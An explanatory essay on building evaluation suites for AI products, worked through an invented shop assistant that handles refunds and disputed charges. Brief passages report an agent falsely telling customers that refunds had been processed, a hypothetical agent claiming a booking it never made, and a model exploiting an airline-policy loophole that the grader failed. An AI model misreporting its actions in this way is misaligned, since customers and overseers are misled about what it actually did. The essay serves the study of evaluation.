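# Evaluation Suites as Definitions of AI Product Quality

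## What an evaluation suite is and how its score steers a product

An evaluation suite is a collection of test cases, with rules for grading them, that people use to score an artificial intelligence system. Developers who build products on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, need these suites because reading the code reveals little about how the product will behave. The same question can produce different answers, and a small change to the instructions can improve one kind of answer while making another worse. So a team runs the suite before and after a change and compares the scores. The scores help the team decide which instructions and model to use and whether to release a new version. Over many such decisions, the product comes to resemble whatever scores well on the suite, so the suite becomes the working definition of quality, whether or not anyone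 intended it to.

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about orders, refunds and disputed charges. The assistant can look up an order, read the shop's refund policy, issue a refund and pass a conversation to a member of staff. Questions about where a parcel is are easy, but disputed charges are harder. A customer who sees two charges for one pair of shoes may have paid twice, may have forgotten buying a second pair, or may be looking at a temporary hold that the bank will release. The shop's managers want the assistant to be "helpful and accurate", but nobody can test for that until someone turns the phrase into specific cases.

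### From one attempt to a score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines most of the basic vocabulary. ("Evals" is short for evaluations, and an agent is a system that works through a task in several steps using software tools.) A test case is one task with defined inputs and success criteria. For the shop, it might consist of a customer's message, a mock order database and the condition that exactly one refund of £40 exists at the end. A trial is one attempt at a test case, and a team usually runs several because outputs vary between attempts.

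Each trial produces a transcript, the complete record of messages, tool calls and intermediate results, and an outcome, the state of the world when the trial ends. Anthropic illustrates the difference with an agent that books flights. The transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A team that checked only the closing message would pass an agent that never made the booking.

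A grader is the code, language model or person that scores a trial, and one case can have several. In a sample refund case from Anthropic's guide, a language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly, while code checks that the refund went through and the support ticket is closed. Further checks require the agent to verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to 100 or less and finish within ten turns. The team must decide whether to require every grader to pass, set a threshold on a weighted total, or mix the two. Suppose the shop has 50 cases, runs each four times and requires every grader to pass. If 164 of the 200 trials succeed, the score is 82%. The score measures the whole system, meaning the model plus the software that feeds it instructions and tools, so changing either one requires a new run.

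A benchmark is a suite that organisations share to compare systems. Benchmarks can steer far more than one product. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls them the "rulers" of AI because they both measure the field and govern it. According to the magazine, a 1987 benchmark of speech transcription showed that the most advanced AI of the day did no better than simple statistical methods, which helped dry up research funding for 25 years. Then in 2012 a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, brought the funding back.

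People use "evals" to mean both benchmarks and a product's own suite, but the two measure different things. *AI Evals*, a guide based on Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar's courses for engineers and product managers, gives the example of an agent that cancels orders. Its developers need to know whether it picked the right order and whether it waited for the cancellation to succeed before confirming it to the customer. They can learn little about either from a high score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, because the benchmark has no access to the company's systems.

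### What the score decides

The prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, is the easiest part of such a product to change. In *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, Eugene Yan describes the usual process. Developers score a baseline, which may be a very simple prompt, then score every change and keep those that help.

The choice of tests can affect whether a product change is kept, as Anthropic found in April 2026. Its newest model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so engineers working on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, added a line to the prompt that capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100 unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions in the evaluations the team ran, and the change shipped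 on 16 April. While investigating users' complaints, which also had two other causes, the engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the line on 20 April. The drop was small, and Anthropic attributes the harm to the line in combination with other prompt changes, but the company now commits itself to running a broad suite on every change to that prompt.

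Scores also guide the choice of model. When GitHub was adding models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its coding assistant Copilot, it ran more than 4,000 offline tests, which use stored cases before anything reaches users. GitHub describes taking about 100 working code repositories, breaking them on purpose so that their own tests failed, and checking whether a candidate model could repair them. Another collection held more than 1,000 technical questions. A person still has to weigh some results against each other, and GitHub gives the example of a model whose suggestions users accept more often but which responds more slowly. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, does something close to what the invented shop would need. According to OpenAI, Intercom tests each new OpenAI model on transcripts of real support conversations, including refunds that take several steps, and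 uses the results to plan live trials that compare models on actual customers.

A score can also change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader assigns each attempt a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The grader can be the same one a team wrote for testing. AI Engineer's guide to simulated environments for agents describes a tool that runs an agent on a task and verifies the resulting state. That run doesn't have to involve training, but the same task can later supply rewards. Errors in the grader then do more harm, because they affect how the next system behaves as well as how a finished one is scored. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that when a reliable grader is hard to get but good examples are easy to produce, it is more practical to train a model to imitate those examples.

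The most direct use of a score is to block a release. When the team behind Fin gave the agent more context, the new version began to promise things it could not do at the time, and it told customers it had already processed their refunds. The team's model judge, a language model that grades the agent's answers, detected a significant rise in false statements, so the team blocked the release. After about two months of prompt changes and reviews, the team had a version that resolved more conversations than the original and made fewer false statements. The team says it would have shipped a worse agent without the judge. Intercom's *Announcing Evals and Releases* describes a feature that lets the company's customers, and not only engineers, run an evaluation on their own changes before publishing them.

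### The suite as a specification

In ordinary software, colleagues can read the code to see how a programmer interpreted the brief, but much of a language model's behaviour is not written down anywhere. Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same specification and form different ideas of how the system should treat edge cases, and that an evaluation suite resolves the ambiguity.

Suppose the shop's brief reads "give refunds within 30 days of delivery, and be helpful". A customer asks for a refund on day 32. The courier had left the parcel with a neighbour, who handed it over a week late. One engineer thinks the brief calls for a polite refusal, and another thinks it calls for a member of staff to look at the case. Both readings are defensible. Then somebody adds a test case that requires the assistant to issue no refund and pass the conversation to staff. This settles the disagreement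 until somebody edits the case, because any prompt that leads the assistant to refuse politely without involving staff now loses a point.

OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) likens evaluations to product requirement documents, which set out what a product must do. People can read a requirements document generously and fill its gaps with common sense, but a score is applied more literally, especially as machines do more of the work. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler (a program that translates source code into something a computer can run) without supervision. The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he warns that the component that checks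 the work has to be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem.

A specification can also be wrong, or at least debatable. On a benchmark that simulates airline customer service, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better booking. The grader marked this as a failure. Anthropic regards the solution as better for the user, and it probably was, but an airline might object. The test case contained a choice about whose interests the agent should serve, though probably no one had thought of it as a decision.

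If the suite is a specification, it seems natural to write it before building anything, and both Yan and Anthropic recommend this under the name "eval-driven development". Husain and Shankar generally advise against it because they think language models can fail in too many ways to predict. In their view, teams that write tests first spend effort on imagined errors when they could be reading real conversations and testing for errors they have found. They make an exception for constraints known in advance, such as a rule never to mention competitors, which narrows the dispute a good deal. The shop can write down its refund limit on the first day, but it will learn that customers hate giving their order number twice only by reading their conversations. Both kinds of case constrain the product once they are in the suite.

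### Capability tests and regression tests

An evaluation suite can contain both capability tests and regression tests. Capability tests measure what a system can do at the edge of its ability. Anthropic recommends starting with tasks the agent struggles with, so that the pass rate is low and has room to improve. Regression tests check that the system still does what it used to do. They should pass nearly 100% of the time, since any drop suggests that something has broken. Once a system reliably passes a capability test, that test can become a regression test.

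For the shop, looking up a parcel belongs among the regression tests, while a double charge that involves two orders and a partial refund belongs, for now, among the capability tests. Averaging the two together is a mistake because gains in one can hide losses in the other. Say the suite has 80 regression cases, all passing, and 20 capability cases, of which 6 pass. The score is 86%. An engineer then rewrites the prompt for disputed charges, and now 10 capability cases pass but 4 regression cases fail. The score is still 86%, even though four things customers could rely on before the change have stopped working.

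Carlini ran into this problem near the end of the compiler project, when the agents began to break existing functions almost every time they added a new one. He introduced stricter automatic checks to prevent this, but he reports that new features and fixes still frequently broke existing functions as the project neared the limits of the model's ability.

### Vague suites and narrow ones

A suite can fail as a definition by being too vague. Suppose the shop's only criterion is that the assistant "handles the customer well". One reviewer might pass a courteous refusal because it was courteous, while another fails it because the customer left without the money. Vague criteria produce inconsistent judgments, as Anthropic notes, and the score depends partly on who graded. A bad result also doesn't show an engineer what to change. Husain and Shankar describe dashboards on which a composite score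 climbs from 3.2 to 3.7 in a week and everybody feels good without being able to name what improved for users.

A narrow suite, whose criteria cover only part of what users need, is harder to notice because the criteria are clear, the graders agree, and the team knows what to do next. If every refund case in the shop's suite involves a customer who deserves a refund, an assistant that refunds everybody will get full marks. Anthropic faced this problem when deciding how often its chatbot should search the web. Testing only questions that call for a search could have produced a system that searched for almost everything, so the team also wrote cases that the model should answer from its existing knowledge. Balancing the two took many rounds of adjustment. Carlini's compiler shows how much a good score can leave out. It passes 99% of the cases in most compiler test suites, but even with every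 optimisation switched on, it produces less efficient code than GCC, a standard compiler, does with every optimisation switched off.

Pressure to raise the score tends to widen such gaps. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the first reference to the law as a paper that the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote for a Sydney conference in July 1975. Central banks had been trying to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, and each had picked the measure of money with the steadiest link to national income. Goodhart later recalled, in an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that many of these links soon broke down, and that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. His remark was a humorous aside based on limited evidence, and he was very surprised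 when people began to use it seriously.

A product team is in much the same position as those banks. It picks a number that seems to track what customers want, then tries to raise it. A suite that closely matched the shop's complaints in January may match them less well in June, after the team has kept two hundred prompt edits because they raised the score, whether by chance or through a weakness in a grader.

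## Turning "good" into criteria that people can apply

The online shop's managers asked for an assistant that is "helpful and accurate". Accuracy is easier to check than helpfulness, because somebody can compare what the assistant says about an order with the order itself, while no such record exists for helpfulness. Social scientists have long had the same problem with concepts like "democracy" and "ideology", and their methods for turning a concept into a number apply fairly well to AI products.

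### From an idea to a score

The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier argued in *Measurement Validity* (2002) that researchers should separate disputes about a concept from disputes about how to measure it. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts their framework to generative AI. The framework has four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematized concept is one of those meanings, defined explicitly and precisely enough to connect the word to something observable. The instrument is whatever produces the measurements, such as reviewer guidelines, code or a rule for adding up results. The last level is the measurements, or scores.

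People can mean different things by "the assistant is helpful". A customer may mean that they got their money back, a support manager that the customer didn't have to write in again, and a finance manager that the assistant solved the problem without giving refunds the policy forbids. These meanings all belong to the background concept, and the team has to choose among them. Suppose the team settles on a systematized concept in which a conversation is helpful only if it meets three conditions. The request must be resolved within policy or reach a member of staff with the details needed to act on it, the customer must never have to give the same information twice, and the last message must explain what will happen next. For the instrument, the team writes code that looks up refunds and handovers, and gives a reviewer written guidelines for judging the rest. The code and the reviewer check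 50 conversations and 33 pass, so the score is 66%.

Suppose the finance manager thinks 66% is too high. The manager may object that the definition ignores the cost of generous refunds, which is a dispute about the concept. Or the code may count cancelled refunds as completed ones, which is a fault in the instrument. The team can settle the first in a meeting and the second with a bug fix, but it will waste time if it confuses them. Wallach and colleagues add that people who can't read the code can still argue about the definition. Their example is a measure of text that demeans social groups. People from those groups might point out that the definition leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", which a programmer checking the code would probably not notice.

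According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often seem to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms. The crowdworkers who helped build them therefore had to decide for themselves what counts as a stereotype, including whether a true generalisation about a group does.

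Wallach and colleagues argue that existing tests that "kind of work" are no longer enough as systems go into more and more real settings. They also say that a team that has already thought about its assumptions can write them down quickly; the shop's definition takes a few lines.

### How well benchmarks define what they measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how published benchmarks deal with it. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, they answered a fixed set of questions about its target,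 tasks, scoring and claims.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of all the papers therefore offered a widely accepted definition. A contested definition isn't necessarily a mistake, since a paper that picks one meaning of "harmlessness" and states it has done what Wallach and colleagues ask for. The papers that gave no definition are harder to defend, as are the 84.0% that compared models without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Of all the papers, 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

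The reviewers had some trouble applying the review's own criteria consistently. Two of them independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight parts. The examples here apply it to the shop.

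| Recommendation | What it could mean for the shop |
|---|---|
| Define the target | Write down what "helpful" covers and what it leaves out |
| Measure only the target | Don't fail a correct refund over the format of a date |
| Choose representative tasks | Sample every kind of request, including the rare ones |
| Admit the limits of reused data | Note where borrowed cases assume a different refund policy |
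| Prepare for contamination | Keep some cases private, so that they stay out of training data |
| Use statistics to compare systems | Report a margin of error with each score |
| Analyse the errors | Read the failures and check that they really are unhelpful |
| Justify the test's validity | Explain why passing these cases should matter to customers |

Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. Its creators describe its scope clearly, but they say the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, which a single score can't separate. Bean and colleagues consider the benchmark generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, but find its validity less clear when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning. The shop could make the same mistake by calling its suite a test of helpfulness when all the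 cases are about refunds.

A good definition of a quality doesn't guarantee that a test measures that quality. One way to check is to compare how different tests rank the same systems. Tests of the same quality should produce similar rankings, which psychologists call convergent validity, and tests of different qualities should produce less similar ones, which they call discriminant validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings from the 48 benchmarks that gave usable results. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept, such as bias, often produced only weakly related rankings. Reasoning benchmarks showed little discriminant validity, because their rankings matched those of knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched each other. Whether two benchmarks both used a model judge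 was a better predictor of similar rankings than whether they shared a subject.

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes the question "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy are closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is also often the only bias result that companies report with a new model.

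Safety benchmarks may also agree weakly because "bias" is several different things, and Desai and colleagues don't treat low correlations as proof of poor design. They also found a case where the definitions worked. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and later ones test whether it refuses harmless requests. Models that do well on one kind tend to do badly on the other, as one would expect if the two measure different failures.

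Another approach is to estimate the abilities behind a large set of scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used results from 4,395 models on 19 tasks. A standard method from psychology found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared and could be mistaken for a general ability. Kearns argues that this factor mostly reflects model size, and proposes a method that accounts for size and finds two large factors instead. However, a version that ignored size and only rescaled the scores found almost the same two factors, so the rescaling may explain most of the result. Kearns's method also predicted results on unseen tasks with a lower average error than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant. The method is promising but not yet ready for routine use.

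Researchers also disagree about where definitions should come from. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) recommends mapping how a concept relates to neighbouring concepts before building any test. For reasoning, Freiesleben would start from an established theory of human cognition, partly because people will understand the word in its human sense anyway. Kearns thinks adopting such a theory wholesale would misrepresent models, because models and people are different kinds of system. The shop doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it has real conversations to learn from and doesn't need a general theory of helpfulness.

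### Finding criteria in real conversations

Error analysis means reading transcripts to find out how a product fails before deciding what to test. *AI Evals* describes a procedure in which someone who knows the customers, perhaps an experienced support agent, reads about 100 varied conversations and writes free-form notes on anything that looks wrong. The guide recommends reading at least the first 30 without AI help, because a model's guesses can bias the reader. It suggests that beginners note only the first failure in each conversation, since early mistakes often cause later ones. The reader records problems even when the model isn't to blame, such as when the assistant says a parcel has shipped but can't give the customer a tracking link because it has no means of fetching one. The team looks for causes after it decides which problems to fix.

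The reader then groups similar notes, names each group and counts the notes in it. A language model can help group the notes and search the remaining conversations for similar failures, but a person accepts or rejects each suggestion. The reader stops when new conversations no longer add a group or change an existing one.

Suppose the shop's reader finds a problem in 46 of 100 conversations:

| First thing that went wrong | Conversations | What the team does |
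|---|---|---|
| Asked for an order number the customer had already given | 17 | Writes a criterion |
| Described a temporary hold as a second payment | 12 | Writes a criterion |
| Said a refund had gone through when it hadn't | 8 | Writes a criterion, before the others |
| Gave no tracking link | 5 | Builds the missing tool |
| Various others | 4 | Keeps reading |

The team sets priorities by harm as well as by count. False statements about refunds are rarer than repeated questions, but they do more harm, so the team deals with them first. The team can now replace "handles refunds well" with "says a refund has gone through only if the payment record shows one". A reviewer can apply that criterion without guessing what the managers meant, and code may be able to do part of the checking.

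*A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes how Nurture Boss, a company with an AI assistant for the apartment industry, went through this process. Three kinds of problem accounted for more than 60% of those the team found. One was handling dates. The assistant failed 66% of the time when people said things like "let's schedule a tour two weeks from now". The team wrote tests for these failures, and success at handling dates rose from 33% to 95%. This is one client's story from a consultant who teaches the method, and the improvement is on tests the team built for that problem. The team still learns more from this improvement than it would from a rise in a generic "helpfulness score".

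Starting from transcripts also helps reviewers notice problems they weren't looking for, according to *AI Evals*. Reviewers who start with a detailed rubric can become so busy checking each item that they miss everything else, such as customers' frustration when a support agent follows the policy exactly and passes their refund request to a person.

### Why criteria change during grading

Even a careful reader won't get the criteria right the first time. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners who work with language models use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes automatic checks for them. The participants judged how well a model had picked out the named entities, such as people and companies, in 100 tweets, marking outputs as good or bad. EvalGen selected the checks that best matched their marks.

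The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure what to do about hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Several went back to change earlier grades, while one twice gave a bad grade to an acceptable output to stay consistent with earlier grades.

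Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't completely determine their criteria before judging some outputs. Their study, with nine people in sessions of roughly an hour, was too small and short to show how large the effect usually is. Most participants were also grading an assigned task, which may have made their standards less settled than usual. But Husain saw the same thing on a real product, a tool from the software company Honeycomb that writes database queries. Phillip Carter realised while reviewing its output that he had been judging certain edge cases inconsistently. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) points out that several tools for auditing model judges still require users to specify their criteria at the start.

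Drift can make criteria worse as well as better. Someone who relaxes "all" to "most" after seeing the model's output may have learned that the original rule was too strict, or may have got used to poor work. A useful test is whether the reason for the change would persuade somebody who had never seen the output. That person could be persuaded by "Customers don't mind a second question when two orders look alike", but not by "The assistant nearly always does this".

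Changing the criteria also breaks comparisons over time. If the shop's score was 70% under the old rule and is 78% under the new one, the assistant may not have improved. To find out, the team has to grade the old outputs again under the new rule. Even with criteria drift, a team still needs to write its criteria down, because otherwise nobody would notice that the standard had changed.

### What a vague criterion costs

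Vague criteria make real progress harder to see. Suppose a new prompt raises the share of good conversations from 70% to 80%, but the criterion is so vague that reviewers mislabel 20% of cases at random. Before the change, 100 conversations contain 70 good ones, of which reviewers pass 56, and 30 bad ones, of which they wrongly pass 6, so the measured score is 62%. After the change, they pass 64 of the 80 good ones and 4 of the 20 bad ones, so the score is 68%, a measured gain of six points when the real gain is ten.

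In general,

measured gain = true gain × (1 − *a* − *b*)

where *a* is the share of bad cases that pass by mistake and *b* is the share of good cases that fail by mistake. With both at 20%, the team sees 60% of the true gain. With both at 50%, the reviewers might as well toss coins, and the gain disappears. *RubricCraft* (2026) uses these two error rates to test rubrics themselves, treating a rubric as a test that can be wrong.

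The smaller gap also takes more cases to detect. The number needed grows with the random variation in the scores, which for a pass rate *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), and shrinks with the square of the gap. Accurate labels give

(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ 0.10² = 37

and the noisy ones give

(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.68 × 0.32) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 126

which is about 3.4 times as many. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real gain), the shop would need about 990 cases for each version instead of about 290. If clearer wording cut the mislabelling to 5%, it would need only about 1.3 times as many as with perfect labels. An afternoon spent rewriting the criterion would probably be cheaper than collecting 700 more conversations for each version.

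A team can't observe its mislabelling rate directly, but it can have two people grade the same conversations separately and check how often they agree. If each mislabels 20% at random, they will agree 68% of the time, because they are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. A team that hasn't done this calculation may think 68% agreement is acceptable.

Vague criteria can also cause systematic errors, which are worse than random ones. If a vague criterion leads reviewers to favour longer or warmer replies, a version that writes such replies can appear to improve when it hasn't, and adding cases will only make the team more confident in the mistake. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that single overall scores similarly leave judges open to cues that have little to do with quality. It recommends splitting quality into explicit criteria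 that a grader can check one at a time. Husain recommends grading each reply pass or fail rather than from 1 to 5, because people struggle to say what separates a 3 from a 4.

Clear wording helps only if the grader follows it, and model judges don't always do so. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria, which should have reversed every verdict, but the verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases in one set of tests and 32.2% in another.

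### Whether precise criteria leave out taste

Designers and writers often worry, rightly, that a list of checks will reward competent but lifeless work. The shop's definition of "helpful" doesn't cover tone, so an assistant could meet every criterion in this section with replies that read like form letters.

Anthropic reports that Descript, which makes video-editing software, built the tests for its editing agent around three criteria: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well. A damaged file or an ignored instruction is fairly easy to recognise. Whether an edit is done well is partly a matter of taste, and Descript kept that as a separate criterion. People graded the results by hand at first. Later the company moved to model judges, with criteria from the product team and periodic checks against human judgment.

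Separating the three keeps an elegant edit from making up for a lost file, but it doesn't explain what "well" means. For that, Anthropic offers a more general rule: a good test case is one on which two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict. Two experienced editors may agree that a cut is clumsy without being able to state a principle that it breaks. If they reliably agree, the suite can include taste, with examples of good and bad cuts in place of a definition.

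*AI Evals* instead recommends putting one expert, a "benevolent dictator", in charge of quality decisions. This avoids endless meetings, and a product probably benefits from consistent taste. But the criteria may work only when that person applies them. A team can follow both pieces of advice by having one expert decide on the criteria and another grade a few dozen conversations using only the written version. Where the two disagree, either the written criteria are unclear or the experts want different things.

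Better wording can't fix the second kind of disagreement. Anthropic acknowledges that experts may differ over whether a research summary is comprehensive. The objection about taste is strongest here, because a strict two-expert rule would drop such cases and the score would cover only the parts of quality that experts agree on. The shop's two support managers may never agree on whether a joke belongs in a reply about a late birthday present. A criterion either way would only impose one manager's preference, so the team leaves humour out of the pass mark and plans to ask customers instead.

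## Choosing test cases that represent real use

Once the online shop has criteria, it needs conversations to apply them to, and its choice of conversations can affect the score more than most changes to the assistant do. Suppose version A of the assistant correctly handles 96% of questions about order status, 80% of refund requests and 50% of disputed charges. It would score 96% on a suite of order-status questions and 50% on a suite of disputed charges. The managers couldn't learn from either score how well it serves their customers.

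### Where cases come from

A random sample of live conversations is the obvious source of test cases, and it will resemble the traffic apart from chance variation. For the shop, 100 random conversations will include about 70 questions about order status, 20 refund requests and 10 disputed charges, so most of the sample will be requests the assistant already handles well. Rare problems may be missing. If one conversation in 100 involves a stolen card, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. The traffic also depends on what customers expect. People who got a poor answer about a disputed charge may phone next time, so their later questions won't appear in the data.

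Reported failures are a more concentrated source of problems. Anthropic recommends looking through the bug tracker and support queue, and starting with the problems that affect users most. But few users give feedback, and those who do are self-selected and tend to report severe problems. They also report only what they notice and mind. A customer who got a refund they weren't entitled to has no reason to complain, so a suite built from complaints would push the shop towards an assistant that is too generous with refunds.

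Experts can write cases that nobody has reported yet, such as a customer who requests the same refund by chat and by email. But they tend to include too many difficult or interesting situations, and they write too clearly. A support manager may invent a customer who gives an order number, a date and a description of the problem, when a real customer may write "wheres my stuff".

A language model can produce hundreds of synthetic messages in minutes, but they mostly cover situations the team thought to ask for. Husain recommends using models to generate user messages but never the expected answers, which could inherit the model's biases and limitations. Yan (2025) warns in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* that when a strong model is asked to write defective answers for testing graders, the defects tend to be more exaggerated or more subtle than those in production. Yan prefers to collect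 the mistakes a weaker model makes when asked for good answers.

A suite can mix these sources, but the team should record where each case came from. Husain built a tool for reading conversations with an estate agents' assistant, and it showed whether each one began with a synthetic message or one from a real user. Without such labels, the team can't separate the cases that resemble real use from those it chose for other reasons.

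### Before launch

Before launch, when there is no traffic to sample and there are no complaints about the assistant, the shop can start with the checks its developers already run by hand, which Anthropic suggests turning into the first test cases. It probably also has years of emails between customers and its human staff. These show what customers ask about and how often, though people may write differently to a chatbot.

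For the rest, the team has to guess. In *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, Husain (2024) tells teams to make educated guesses about how people will use a product, generate inputs from them, and let a small group of users refine the guesses. Husain later described a systematic way to do this, using the estate agents' assistant from the software company Rechat. The team listed four features (such as property search), four scenarios (such as a search with no matches) and four kinds of client (such as a first-time buyer). These give 64 combinations, and a language model can write a realistic request for any of them.

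The shop could do the same with its three types of request, four scenarios and three kinds of customer, which make 36 combinations. If one scenario is a customer with two similar orders, the mock database has to contain both, or the assistant will find the right order without having to choose. Husain recommends checking that every generated request triggers its intended scenario. For example, a search meant to have no matches should return nothing. The test data should also respect the business's real constraints, which for Rechat included actual listing numbers, agents' calendars and the notice periods for viewings.

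Synthetic cases can test actions as well as answers. At Rechat, a model wrote pairs of instructions, one to create a contact and one to look up the same contact. If the lookup didn't return exactly one result, one of the two steps had failed.

A grid like this is good for finding gaps, but its pass rate is a poor predictor of how well the product will work in real use. With one test case per combination, a third of the shop's test cases would concern disputed charges, which make up only a tenth of its traffic. Husain reports that synthetic cases often stay in a suite after real data arrives. That seems reasonable for rare situations, as long as nobody treats the combined score as the share of customers who get good service.

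### What past failures can measure

Failures accumulate quickly once people start using the product. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple cases from real failures, because early changes often have effects large enough to show up in a small suite. If the shop fixes the way its assistant reads order numbers, the assistant might go from passing 5 of 30 cases to passing 22. A mature product improves in smaller steps and may need a larger, harder suite to detect them. Anthropic finds that many teams put off building a suite because they think they need hundreds of cases, but waiting makes the work harder. Early on, teams can easily turn product requirements into test cases, while later they have to work out from a live system what counts as success.

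Such a suite helps a team decide what to fix, but it can't estimate how good the product is overall. Suppose the assistant handles 880 of 1,000 conversations well, and the team turns the 120 failures into its suite. The current version therefore scores 0%. A new prompt fixes 60 of the failures but spoils 70 of the conversations that used to go well. The suite score rises to 50%, while the live pass rate falls from 88% to 87%. The suite doesn't reveal the loss because it contains nothing that the old version got right.

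Some of the gain could also be luck. If an assistant answers a question correctly nine times out of ten and the team saves one of its failures as a test case, the assistant will probably pass that test on the next run even if nobody has changed anything.

Sometimes a team deliberately includes a higher share of failures than occurs in real use. For checking a model judge, Yan recommends at least 50 to 100 failures among 200 or more labelled outputs, because five are too few to show whether the judge catches them. Failures may then make up a quarter to a half of the set, a share chosen to test the judge rather than to match how often the product fails.

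### Testing both directions

A suite can also mislead a team when all its cases call for the same behaviour. If every question in Anthropic's web-search tests had needed a search, a model that searched every time would have scored well. The team instead balanced questions that needed a search, such as a request for the weather, with questions the model should answer from existing knowledge, such as "who founded Apple?" The team could then see whether the model searched too little or too much, and it still adds cases as new problems come up.

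A suite that tests when a model searches needs more than a few questions that don't require a search. If 90 questions need a search and 10 don't, a model that always searches scores 90% and beats a more sensible model that makes the right choice 85% of the time on both kinds of question. With 50 of each, the first model scores 50% and the second still scores 85%.

The shop needs the same balance when it tests whether the assistant passes conversations to staff, or it will end up with an assistant that passes on all of them. The most useful pairs of cases differ in a single fact. For example, the shop's policy allows a refund if a customer changes their mind about a pair of shoes 29 days after delivery, but not 31 days after. An assistant that ignores the date will get one of the two cases wrong, whether it tends to grant refunds or refuse them.

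### Sampling by group and choosing weights

A balanced suite no longer has the same mix as the traffic, but the team can correct for that. In stratified sampling, a team divides the traffic into groups, takes a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by its share of the traffic. The shop might take 50 conversations of each type. That gives it 50 disputed charges, whereas 150 conversations chosen at random from all the traffic would include only about 15. It then calculates

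overall pass rate = 0.70 × order-status rate + 0.20 × refund rate + 0.10 × disputed-charge rate

The team still has to choose cases at random within each group. If all 50 disputed charges come from complaints, the formula will understate the assistant's performance, however carefully the team weights the groups.

Test cases can also be weighted by something other than their share of traffic. Suppose an engineer writes a version B that handles refunds and disputed charges better but order status worse.

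| | Share of traffic | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 70% | 96% | 90% |
| Refunds | 20% | 80% | 84% |
| Disputed charges | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| **Average weighted by traffic** | | **88.2%** | **87.3%** |
| **Average with equal weights** | | **75.3%** | **83.0%** |

Version A scores higher if the shop weights the groups by traffic, and version B scores higher if it weights them equally. More data won't settle which version is better, because the two averages reflect different judgments about how much each failure matters. With traffic weights, a customer who has to ask twice about a parcel counts as much as one who never gets back £80 that the shop charged by mistake. Equal weighting also reflects a judgment. Order-status questions are seven times as common as disputed charges, so a failed answer about a disputed charge counts seven times as much as a failed answer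 about order status.

The shop could instead weight failures by the harm they do. In 100 typical conversations, version A fails on 2.8 order-status questions, 4 refunds and 5 disputed charges, and version B fails on 7, 3.2 and 2.5. If a failed refund does as much harm as a failed order-status answer, version B does less harm overall as long as a failed disputed charge is more than 1.36 times as bad as either. The managers can agree on that without a precise estimate of harm. But they should set the weights before they see the results, or they will be tempted to pick weights that favour the version they already like.

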